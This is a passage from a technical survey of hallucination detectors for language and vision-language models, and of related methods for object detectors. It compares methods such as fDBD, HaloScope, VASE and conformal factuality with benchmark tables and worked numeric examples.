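The next table gives AUROCs on CommonsenseQA and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and AQuA. None of the methods needs training, although Liu and colleagues chose k for fDBD separately for each model and dataset.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen2.5 7B: CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
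| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| NCI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| fDBD | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

fDBD beat perplexity in every column, by 0.03 to 0.11. Its lead over the best older method in each column, including some that the table leaves out, was only 0.01 to 0.04. AQuA's test had just 254 questions, so a lead of 0.03 there could easily be chance. The scores cost almost nothing to compute. Generating a token took 31.9 milliseconds without a hallucination detector and 32.7 with fDBD.

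The advantage over perplexity also appeared in other models. With Qwen3 32B, fDBD scored 0.66 on CommonsenseQA, 0.81 on GSM8K and 0.65 on AQuA, compared with 0.58, 0.77 and 0.54 for perplexity. NCI was less reliable and scored slightly below perplexity on GSM8K. Both methods beat perplexity with Mistral 7B, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

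The comparison could have tested the new scores against stronger baselines. None of the sampling methods compared only the final answers, even though valid solutions to the same problem can differ. Taking more samples barely helped, as SelfCheckGPT scored 0.66 on AQuA with three samples and 0.67 with ten. Another baseline, which uses the highest token probability at each step, scored exactly 0.500 on several Qwen models. A score that never varied would produce that figure, so this baseline may not have worked properly. It is the closest text equivalent of MSP, the simplest OoD filter, so a fair test against it would have been useful.

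There is also no comparison of fDBD with a trained probe. In *OpenHalDet*, the SAPLMA probe beat perplexity by 0.10 on mathematics with the same model, Llama 3.2 3B (0.76 against 0.67). On GSM8K, fDBD beat perplexity by 0.07. The comparison is rough because the questions and labels differ, but someone who already has labelled answers has no clear reason to prefer fDBD.

On TruthfulQA, which is full of popular misconceptions, NCI and fDBD both scored 0.68 with Llama 3.2 3B, and perplexity scored 0.64. The modest scores are unsurprising, because a model that has thoroughly learned a myth may be far from any decision boundary when repeating it. Liu and colleagues also report that the advantage can shrink on trivia, where answers have only a few tokens to average over.

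### Measuring how unusual an answer is

The Mahalanobis distance tests familiarity. Kang and colleagues credit it to Lee and others, who proposed it for classifiers in 2018. An out-of-distribution filter for bounding boxes measures the distance to the nearest class. Written answers don't belong to classes, so the text version in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) averages the last hidden states over the answer's tokens and measures how far that average is from the centre of the training examples, treated as one group.

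That benchmark also covers two variants. Robust density estimation first reduces the number of dimensions, then estimates the shape of the cloud in a way that a few odd examples can't distort much. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second cloud, made from general text on many subjects. This should cancel out whatever makes a text unusual in any setting, such as rare words. An answer at a distance of 60 from the task's examples and 62 from general text scores −2, while one at 50 and 45 scores 5, so the second counts as riskier although it is closer to the task's examples.

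These distances did very badly in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, which compared 46 scores on four tasks and three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and robust density estimation was among the five worst in 7. A randomly ranked score would be among the five worst in about one combination.

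The paper's suggested explanation is that a hallucinated answer is still ordinary output from the model, so its hidden states needn't be unusual. The analogy with vision is again weak here, because a false date looks much like a true one, whereas a camel looks different from the training photographs. The choice of layer and reference examples may also have contributed, as it did with the Mahalanobis filter for boxes, so the results on text may not be final.

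Several newer methods still use a distance but change what they measure it from or how they combine it. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a distance for every token at every layer and averages the distances, instead of averaging the hidden states first. If two tokens deviate from the centre by +3 and −3, their average state lies at the centre and looks normal, but their average squared distance is 9. The method also uses a correctness criterion to select the tokens for its reference cloud, so the distance comes closer to measuring whether an answer resembles correct answers than whether it resembles the training data.

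For answers based on retrieved documents, the prompt can be the reference. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) compares the hidden states of the prompt's tokens with those of the answer's, using maximum mean discrepancy. The squared form of this measure adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If all three averages are 0.8, the result is 0. If the similarity between the groups is only 0.5, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6, which indicates a higher risk of hallucination. The method needs no access to the model's training corpus, but it uses a training set to choose which attention heads to read. It suits answers that depart from the documents, but it may miss an answer that copies the wrong year from the right passage, because the hidden states of such an answer may stay close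 to those of the prompt.

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) trains a density model, which estimates how probable each hidden state is, and flags tokens where the probability suddenly drops. The training data contain pairs of factual and hallucinated examples, and an extra loss term pushes the hallucinated ones into regions of low probability. VOS similarly trains object detectors with artificial outliers. But a method that learns from labelled hallucinations is a kind of supervised probe, so any success it has is weak evidence that hallucinations are anomalies to begin with.

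### HaloScope

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) presents a method for finding hallucinations in unlabelled answers, such as those a chatbot produces every day. It assumes that a share π of the answers is hallucinated. The method has four steps.

1. Record the hidden state of each answer's last token at one layer, and subtract the average over all answers.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions v in which the hidden states vary most. Each direction has a singular value σ, which is larger when the variation is larger.
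3. Score each hidden state f by how far it extends along these k directions: ζ = (1/k) Σ σ (f · v)².
4. Treat answers with scores above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as true, and train a small neural network to tell them apart. This network then scores new answers.

Suppose one direction separates true answers from false ones, and σ is 1. Three true answers lie at −1 and one hallucination lies at 3, so the average is zero. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the hallucination stands out. If two of the four answers are hallucinated, with the true ones at −2 and the false ones at 2, all four score 4. If three are hallucinated, the one true answer stands out instead. HaloScope therefore depends on hallucinations being a minority, as Du and colleagues' description of the method implies, or on labels that can be used to check whether high scores mark true answers instead of hallucinations.

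The idea comes from out-of-distribution (OoD) detection. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), by Du, Li and two others, presents SAL, a method for mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar data. SAL first trains a classifier on familiar examples alone. For each unlabelled example, it then computes the gradient, which shows how the classifier would have to change to fit that example, and compares it with a reference gradient from the familiar data. Examples whose gradients extend far along the main direction of variation become candidate outliers, and a second classifier learns to separate them from the familiar examples. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* includes both SAL and HaloScope.

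HaloScope keeps this sequence but uses hidden states instead of gradients. Du and colleagues describe their earlier OoD work as different in both approach and problem. One important difference is that SAL measures from a clean set of familiar examples, while HaloScope measures from the average of the mixture, which moves as the share of hallucinations changes. SAL's proof that outliers extend further on average concerns gradients measured from the clean reference, so it doesn't cover HaloScope.

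In the original tests with LLaMA 2 7B, HaloScope beat semantic entropy by 0.16 on TruthfulQA and came close to a classifier trained on labels, which scored 0.81. Once trained, it needs only one answer per question. But Du and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. An ordinary probe can work with a few hundred, so HaloScope saves less labelling than the term "unlabeled" suggests.

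Two comparisons from 2026 gave much lower scores.

| Test | Language model | HaloScope's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, original paper | LLaMA 2 7B | 0.79 |
| Trivia, original paper | LLaMA 2 7B | 0.77 |
| Conversational questions, original paper | LLaMA 2 7B | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA, *PARALLAX* | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 |
| RAGTruth, *PARALLAX* | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 |
| HaluBench, *PARALLAX* | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 |
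| Eight sets of questions, *OpenHalDet* | Four models, 3B to 14B | 0.57–0.61 |
| Mathematics, *OpenHalDet* | Four models, 3B to 14B | 0.64–0.70 |

Neither comparison is a clean replication. *PARALLAX* describes HaloScope as a measure of how badly the main directions reconstruct a hidden state, which depends on the part of the state outside those directions. The original score uses the part inside them. *PARALLAX* also mentions a rerun with corrected official code, so it is unclear which version produced the scores. Exactly half of the answers in its TruthfulQA and HaluBench tests are hallucinated, and HaloScope's score should handle that mixture worst.

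*OpenHalDet* takes hidden states from the last layer and averages them over the answer. Du and colleagues used the last token and found that detection worked best around layers 8 to 14 in LLaMA 2 7B and got worse in later layers. However, *OpenHalDet*'s version uses the training labels to choose the number of directions, the threshold and whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, which gives it an advantage over the original. It still did worse than perplexity on the question sets with all four models. Li is an author of both papers, so the low scores don't come from a rival group with a reason to run the method carelessly.

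HaloScope also came close to the best method on trivia in the sparse autoencoder study by Chen, Fan and colleagues. It can evidently work, but only with the right layer and mixture of answers, and finding those requires labelled data. Someone who has that data could train an ordinary probe on it and compare the two methods before relying on HaloScope.

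## Which methods from text work on images?

Text methods transfer far more easily to vision-language models than to object detectors. A vision-language model writes its answer token by token, so semantic entropy, probes and judge models can run on it with small changes. An object detector outputs boxes, so methods that compare multiple sampled text answers can't be applied to it directly. On vision-language models, trained probes and strong judges clearly beat token-level uncertainty, as they often do on text. Results for semantic entropy vary widely between studies.

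### Semantic entropy with a noisy image

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. When asked about an image, a model may answer from habit, for example by placing a lung problem in the right lower lobe whatever the X-ray shows. *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method, VASE, meant to correct for this by varying the image as well.

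1. The model answers the question ten times, each time about a slightly different copy of the image. The changes are small crops, rotations, shifts and adjustments of brightness or contrast, which are too weak to hide a medical finding.
2. The model also answers the question about a copy with added noise.
3. An entailment model groups all the answers by meaning. Each group gets a probability p from the clean copies and p′ from the noisy one.
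4. The software combines the two into q = softmax(2p − p′), and the entropy of q is the risk score.

Suppose the clean copies give "right lower lobe" a probability of 0.6 and "right middle lobe" 0.4. If adding noise to the image changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the image evidently supported the first answer. The values of 2p − p′ are then 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.73 and 0.27, with an entropy of 0.58. If the noise doesn't change the probabilities, the entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum for two groups.

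However, if the model gives the same answer to every copy, clean or noisy, there is only one group and the score is 0. This can happen either because the finding is obvious despite the noise or because the model ignores the picture, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

Most of the benefit comes from comparing the image with a noisy copy. On chest X-rays with the model CheXagent, plain semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.865. Mild changes to the image alone gave 0.863, the noisy copy alone gave 0.874, and both together gave 0.878.

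Two later studies tested VASE on other models. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) introduced a common test for scores of this kind, with four prompt styles and two ways of grouping answers. *VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used VASE as a baseline for its own method. The table gives AUROCs on VQA-RAD's 451 test questions about radiology images. The *HEDGE* rows use the default prompt and entailment grouping.

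| Tested by | Model | Semantic entropy | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | CheXagent | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Liao and colleagues | LLaVA-Med | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gautam and colleagues | LLaVA-Med | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Gautam and colleagues | Med-Gemma | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gautam and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues | Hulu-4B | 0.49 | 0.66 |

VASE has a large lead only in the last row, where plain semantic entropy does no better than guessing. That baseline looks doubtful because when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with different sampling settings, a simple count of how many samples agreed with the original answer scored exactly 0.50, the same result as giving every answer an identical score. In the other rows, VASE gains or loses at most about 0.02. In Liao and colleagues' tests, its gains were somewhat larger on VQA-RAD's open-ended questions, from 0.03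 to 0.04.

The noisy image helps more when few answers are sampled. Gautam and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL with just one answer from the clean image and one from the noisy image per question. Semantic entropy uses only the clean-image answers and is constant when there is just one, so its AUROC was 0.50. VASE then depends only on whether the noise changed the answer, but it still reached AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.75, depending on the prompt and how the answers were grouped. Sampling more than 10 to 15 answers from each image raised no score by more than 0.02.

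They also grouped answers by the similarity of their sentence vectors, which takes much less compute than checking every pair for entailment. Neither way of grouping was consistently better. Similarity gave the highest score in the test, 0.89 for VASE with Qwen2.5-VL on endoscopy questions, but it was nearly always worse with LLaVA-Med. The comparison also favored similarity, because the researchers tuned its threshold for the best AUROC but did not tune the entailment model.

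Chen and colleagues' method replaces VASE's noise with a targeted mask. While the model writes, the method hides the 10% of image tokens that receive the most attention, then compares the resulting answers with the normal ones. On Hulu-4B, this raised the AUROC from VASE's 0.66 to 0.78, while hiding random tokens instead scored 0.07 lower. The mask requires access to the model's attention weights, whereas VASE's noise only requires control of the input image.

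Liao and colleagues later extended VASE to whole radiology reports. A language model splits the report into claims and writes a question for each, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies. Across three models and two sets of reports, VASE's AUROC on these claims was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than that of plain semantic entropy. The method takes considerable computation, since each claim needs its own set of samples. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) puts the requirement at 20 or more sampled answers per question, plus an entailment model, and proposes a score that takes three runs of the network.

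### Everyday photographs

All those tests used medical images. *Anatomy of a Lie* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods from text on POPE's adversarial questions and on MME, a broader set of perception and reasoning tasks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four vision-language models.

| Method | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.67 |
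| Supervised probe | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| CAD | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Token entropy was unreliable as well as weak. On POPE it ranged from 0.81 with Idefics2 to 0.41, worse than guessing, with Qwen2-VL.

CAD is Xiong and colleagues' own method. The model first describes what it sees and then answers yes or no. The software measures the uncertainty in the description, the entropy of the final answer, and how much the picture still affects the answer once the description is given:

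S = ln p(answer | image, description) − ln p(answer | description)

If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.3 without it, S is 1.10, which means the answer relies on something the description left out. A density model learns which combinations of the three numbers are normal for correct answers, and CAD flags unusual ones.

CAD is an anomaly detector, a type of method that did badly on text, where false answers seldom have unusual hidden states. It may do better because it uses three chosen quantities instead of thousands of raw numbers. The same problem appeared with Qwen2-VL, whose hallucinations overlapped heavily with its correct answers on all three measures. With that model, CAD scored 0.78 on POPE and 0.72 on MME, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for the probe.

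### Probes that mark single words

Longer answers need a score for each word. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,000 unedited answers from six vision-language models to the same 1,500 questions about images, half of them AI-generated. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were each given the correct answer and marked the hallucinated words. They marked exactly the same words in 83% of the answers, including those for training, and people reviewed the disagreements.

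The probes score every token using hidden states from the middle of each network, and the software averages the scores within each word. Each probe was trained on labelled answers from the same model it was tested on. The table gives averages over five models, and the F1 figures are for hallucinated words.

| Method | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 25% | 0.69 |
| Linear probe | 56% | 0.92 |
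| SAPLMA, adapted to tokens | 57% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B as judge | 58% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge | 69% | – |
| OmniDetect, a trained 27B model | 70% | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | 71% | – |

Only about 9% of the words are hallucinated, which is why the F1 is just 57% even with an AUROC of 0.92. Flagging every word would give an F1 of about 17%, so token entropy, with an F1 of 25%, is a poor detector. It also had to use one threshold, set on answers by LLaVA-1.5, for all the models. That can't explain the gap in AUROC, which is also wide, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

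SAPLMA therefore transfers well from text, though its lead over a linear probe is again tiny. A strong judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, did better than both and needs no access to hidden states. It helped write the labels, which may favour it, but this advantage is probably small because Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled nothing and came within about one point of it.

Some of the remaining errors may come from deciding which words to mark. When Shi and colleagues gave OmniDetect the correct answer to each question, its F1 rose only to 74%. Without the answers, it did best on questions about written text and counting (about 80%) and worst on size and shape (about 60%). Errors in written text and counting are often confined to one string of letters or one number.

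### Carrying a probe to another model

A probe trained on one model normally doesn't work on another, because the two models' hidden states have different lengths and arrange information differently. Shi and colleagues' OmniProbe overcomes this problem without hallucination labels for the new model.

1. Train a probe on labelled answers by LLaVA-1.5, then freeze it.
2. Let the new model answer questions, and run the same answers through LLaVA-1.5 as well. Each word now has a hidden state in both models.
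3. Fit a linear map that turns the new model's hidden state for a word into LLaVA's, as closely as possible.
4. To check a new answer, apply the map and then the frozen probe. LLaVA is no longer needed.

Shi and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-4B's labels out of all training. On that model, OmniProbe had an AUROC of 0.91 and an F1 of 48%, compared with an F1 of 21% for token entropy and 66% for GPT-6.1 Sol. On InternVL3.5, the transferred probe and a SAPLMA probe trained on that model both had an AUROC of 0.92, but the transferred probe's F1 was 47% and the SAPLMA probe's was 54%. The probe's ranking of words evidently transfers better than its threshold does. Resetting only the threshold, with a small labelled sample from the new model, might therefore recover much of the lost F1.

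### SHROOM-Visions

The HalluWord probes had access to the model that wrote the answer, but teams in the SHROOM-Visions competition did not. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 27 teams that received only an image, a question and an answer, in up to four languages, and had to mark the hallucinated characters and name the type of error. Any probe therefore had to read the hidden states of a separate observer model.

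The questions came from collections designed to cause mistakes, with false premises or odd objects such as a three-legged cat. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), a paper by one of the teams, reports that 75% of the English training answers contained at least one marked error. Of the marked passages, 40% were inventions and 44% were wrong descriptions of something visible. An object detector that checks whether each named object is present could catch the inventions but would miss most of the wrong descriptions.

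The table shows selected results for English. "Correlation" compares a system's risk score for each character with the share of annotators who marked it, and IoU measures the overlap between the characters marked by the system and those marked by annotators.

| System | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Text-only tagger | 0.35 | 0.28 |
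| Probe on layer 19 of Qwen3.5-4B | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Prompted model without training | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Best system | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The best system, from team TÜRKSAT, combined several judge models and trained smaller vision-language models to imitate them. A system that marks nothing scores 0.16, because about 16% of the English answers had no marked errors and leaving those blank gets full credit.

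The text-only tagger has no access to the image, so it must rely on wording, such as mentions of details that models often invent. It did at least as well as the linear probe, so a probe's score on this material doesn't prove that the probe compares the text with the image. However, the uncertainty is large. The probe's correlation has a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.45, and when the organisers resampled the test data, the winning team's rank ranged from first to tenth.

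### HalluShift++

HalluShift, a hallucination detector for text, computes 62 features from a language model's token probabilities and from how its hidden states and attention change between layers. Nath, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HalluShift++*, found that the detector had serious difficulty with images and added features meant to detect when the text stops reflecting the image. These features compare an early and a late layer of the text decoder, measure how concentrated the attention is, and track falling confidence and repeated words. The new version also scores a caption's objects, attributes and relations separately, so it can flag "red" in "red car" without flagging "car".

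Nath and colleagues report that HalluShift++ has an AUROC up to 64% higher than HalluShift's on captions, but only about 3% higher on text questions. The 64% gain is partly due to HalluShift's low score on those captions, which must have been 0.61 or less because an AUROC can't exceed 1. HalluShift++ also uses each part's position in the caption, which helps predict invented objects even without any signal from inside the model. Testing it without the position feature would show how much the other additions contribute.

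### What replaces sampling in an object detector?

Attention sinks, an idea from language models, already reduce false boxes in some open-vocabulary detectors, but they work by changing the prompt and don't score the output. Scoring boxes by repeated sampling is harder because an object detector, unlike a language model, normally makes no random draws, so a second run on the same picture gives the same boxes.

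Drawing a class at random from each box's probabilities adds no information. If a box has probabilities of 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "cyclist", ten draws will give roughly seven pedestrians and three cyclists, which only approximates the probabilities the object detector already supplied. To get useful variation, the software has to change the network or the image.

**Dropout at test time** varies the network between runs. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal values during training and is normally turned off afterwards. If it stays on, each run gives slightly different boxes. The software then matches boxes from different runs by their overlap (IoU), which corresponds to grouping text answers by meaning.

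Suppose two boxes both average 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "cyclist" over ten runs. For the first box, every run gives 0.5 and 0.5. For the second, five runs give 0.95 and 0.05, and the other five give the reverse. The averaged probabilities have an entropy of 0.69 for both boxes, but the mean entropy of the individual runs is 0.69 for the first box and 0.20 for the second. Subtracting the mean entropy from the entropy of the average gives 0 for the first box and 0.49 for the second, which measures how much the runs disagree. A large difference suggests that the network has learned too little about such an object, while high entropy without disagreement suggests that the image is ambiguous.

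An **ensemble** consists of several object detectors trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. Suppose each of five models finds a given real object 90% of the time and produces a given false box 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, keeping only boxes that at least three models produce retains 99% of the real objects and 0.9% of the false boxes. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because models trained on the same photographs learn the same associations. For example, all five may detect a wheel at the front of a bicycle whose front wheel is missing.

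**Testing altered copies of the image** requires no change to the network. The software might flip, crop or brighten the picture, run the object detector on each copy, and convert the boxes back to the original coordinates. In a picture 640 pixels wide, a horizontal flip moves a box spanning pixels 100 to 200 to pixels 440 to 540. A box that appears in only two of ten copies is suspect. But if the original photograph shows a bicycle without a front wheel, the flipped copy does too, so the detector may produce the same false box on every copy. VASE's test on chest X-rays also gives some reason for caution, since mild changes to the image did not improve semantic entropy until Liao and colleagues added the noisy copy.

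Like sampling in text, all three methods miss errors that every run repeats. They also slow detection. An object detector that handles 30 frames a second would manage three if it had to run ten times per frame. Dropout adds less computation if it affects only the last layers, since the software can reuse the earlier layers' results, but an ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training as well as detection.

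### Would a probe help an object detector?

The probe results above come from models that generate text, so they don't show how well a probe would distinguish real boxes from invented ones in a vision detector. Applying the method directly would mean training a small classifier on the features of boxes labelled as real or invented.

A probe may add less to an object detector than to a language model. Next-token training doesn't label statements as true or false, so those labels give a text probe new information. An object detector is already trained on labels for object and background, so its objectness or class score works like a built-in probe. To improve on that score, a separate probe would have to use other layers or new examples, such as look-alikes missing from the original training data.

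Some filters for unfamiliar objects, such as SAFE and PLUM, already use an object detector's internal features. But they target objects of unknown classes, so their scores don't show whether those features could be used to detect when the network has inferred a wheel from the rest of a bicycle. A fair test would take the real and hallucinated boxes from the same collection of photographs, so that a probe of those features couldn't succeed just by recognising which collection a photograph came from.

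## What can be guaranteed about a hallucination detector?

Test results hold only for the models and datasets tested. Theoretical work can go further by showing whether a hallucination detector could ever succeed with a given kind of training data. It can also guarantee an error rate for an existing score, provided that new cases resemble a labelled sample.

### Learning from true statements alone

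*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats detection as a game. The game starts with a list, possibly infinite, of possible "worlds", each of which is the set of statements true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world to be the real one and also picks a language model, represented as the set of statements it can produce. The model hallucinates if any of those statements is false in the real world.

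At each step, the detector receives one more true statement, and every true statement eventually appears. The detector may also check whether the model can produce particular statements. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates and gets no feedback on the guess. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, however late.

The main theorem links this game to a problem from the 1960s, in which a learner must identify a language from example sentences. A hallucination detector can succeed on a list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same examples. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible if and only if each world has a finite set of statements, called a tell-tale, that no smaller world contained in it includes in full. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from correct examples alone is impossible for most lists of worlds.

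A small example shows the difficulty. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world they are all true, and in each of the others exactly one is false. The language model can produce every statement. Suppose the detector has seen every number up to 1,000 except 7. Either 7 is false or it hasn't appeared yet. The adversary can hold back 7 until the detector guesses "hallucinates", then show it and hold back another number. If this continues forever, every number appears, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector has wrongly guessed "hallucinates" infinitely often. If the detector instead never guesses "hallucinates" while 7 is missing, it fails in the world where 7 is false.

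(The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, is mistaken. The smallest number shown eventually identifies the world, so detection is possible there.)

One half of the proof is simple because a learner that has identified the world can check the model's statements against it. For the other half, the learner keeps every world that contains all the examples seen so far. This eliminates worlds that lack a true statement, but it can't eliminate a world that contains all the true statements and some false ones. The learner therefore gives each remaining world to the hallucination detector as if it were a language model, and picks the first one on the list that passes.

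Generating true statements is easier in this setting. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a program can eventually produce only new, true statements for any countable list of infinite worlds. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends that theory to programs that keep making errors at a limited rate, but it does not study detection.

### What labelled false statements change

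In a second version of the game, the adversary shows every statement, correctly labelled true or false. A hallucination detector can then succeed on any list. It guesses "doesn't hallucinate" until it sees a statement labelled false that the model can produce, and guesses "hallucinates" from then on. If the model can produce a false statement, that statement will eventually appear.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the detector relies on eventually receiving the right label and never generalises from the labels it already has. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a practical detector needs and whether it could still work if some were wrong.

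They see the theorem as support for training with human feedback. That view fits the success of probes trained on labelled answers, and of object detectors trained on look-alike photographs as negative examples. But other information can help a detector too. The detector in the game has no search engine, token probabilities or hidden states, and one that could look up statement 7 would have no difficulty judging it.

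The detector in this game also judges the model as a whole. Every current language model hallucinates sometimes, so that verdict is already known, and users need to know which individual answers are wrong. The game also assumes that there are no prompts, that every statement is clearly true or false, and that time and memory are unlimited. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) drops the last assumption and models judging facts as a membership test that uses little memory. One such test is a Bloom filter, which saves memory by occasionally accepting an item it never stored.

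Clean training data is another strong assumption. Suppose the statements are numbered and exactly one is false in each world on the list. A learner can then succeed by always guessing the lowest number it hasn't seen. But if even one example may be wrong, the adversary can show every number in any world, and the learner can't tell from the examples which statement is false. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* to show how little corruption can make learning impossible.

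### Conformal p-values

Statistical guarantees are more modest and more practical. They start with a calibration set, here a collection of answers known to be correct, and any risk score, such as semantic entropy. The conformal p-value of a new answer is

p = (1 + number of calibration answers that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of calibration answers. If 3 of 99 correct answers look at least as suspicious as the new one, p = 4/100 = 0.04.

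If the new answer is also correct and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its p-value will therefore be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, so flagging every answer with p ≤ 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% of correct answers on average, whatever the model or score. OoD filters that keep 95% of genuine boxes use almost the same calculation.

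The guarantee covers only false alarms. A random score would also satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of hallucinations. The value p is not the probability that an answer is correct. When hallucinations are rare, most flags can still be false alarms.

### Combining several scores

Nobody knows in advance which score will work best on a new task. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, therefore combine four scores that compare sampled answers. Flagging an answer whenever any of the four p-values is 0.10 or less could raise false alarms on up to 40% of correct answers. Their rule sorts the K p-values from lowest to highest and flags the answer if, at any position j,

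p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ α / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) × j/K

Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate. The full rule also includes a small safety margin because the calibration set is finite. With four scores and α = 0.10, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.030, 0.032, 0.035 and 0.20 lead to a flag because the third is below its limit. Three moderately suspicious scores can therefore be enough for a flag, even when none is extreme.

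Magesh, Veeravalli and two colleagues developed the method in 2023 for out-of-distribution detection, using scores that typically came from a network's hidden layers. The text version uses only sampled answers and their probabilities, and it calibrates on questions that the model answers correctly. The proof still holds for text because it doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

The table gives the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, as a range over four open models from 2023 and 2024.

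| Score | Conversational questions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% |
| Semantic entropy, different grouping | 56–71% | 78–90% |
| Overlap in wording | 40–73% | 30–57% |
| Graph of similarities | 61–68% | 85–89% |
| All four combined | 57–71% | 82–91% |

The combination mainly protects against choosing a bad score. It was the best method for three of the four models on trivia but for none on conversational questions.

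The experiment doesn't test the guarantee, because Li and colleagues adjusted the threshold until false alarms reached 10% instead of using the formula. They acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for the theorem. Their labels also favour these scores, which measure how much the samples vary. A question counted as answered correctly only if at least 18 of 20 samples shared enough wording with the reference answer, so a question with varied samples was likely to count as a hallucination.

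### Deleting claims until the rest is correct

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that edits an answer instead of flagging it. The method, called conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims until everything left is correct with a chosen probability.

1. A language model splits each answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. One version counts how many of five further samples contain the claim.
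2. People label the claims in n calibration answers. For each answer, the software records the highest confidence of any false claim, since deleting everything up to that level would leave only true ones.
3. It sorts these n values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the permitted share of answers that still contain an error.
4. In each new answer, it deletes every claim at or below that value.

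With nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth-lowest value. If that is 0.7, a new answer with claims at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 loses the claim at 0.6. The confidence of the new answer's most convincing false claim is equally likely to fall in any of ten places among the nine values, and the threshold removes that claim in eight of them.

On biographies by GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto's method raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%, and kept roughly half of the claims. On mathematics, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points by deleting about 10% of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 answers per task. Across random splits of these answers, the share without a false claim had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a single calibration with a target of 80% could easily result in 71%.

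Higher targets eliminate many answers, even with a recent model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) had GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia up to three times before answering, then filtered its claims. In the table, "answers left" is the share of answers that kept at least one claim, and "fully supported" is the share of those answers that contain no unsupported claim.

| Target | Google queries: answers left | Claims kept | Fully supported | Trivia: answers left | Claims kept | Fully supported |
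|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
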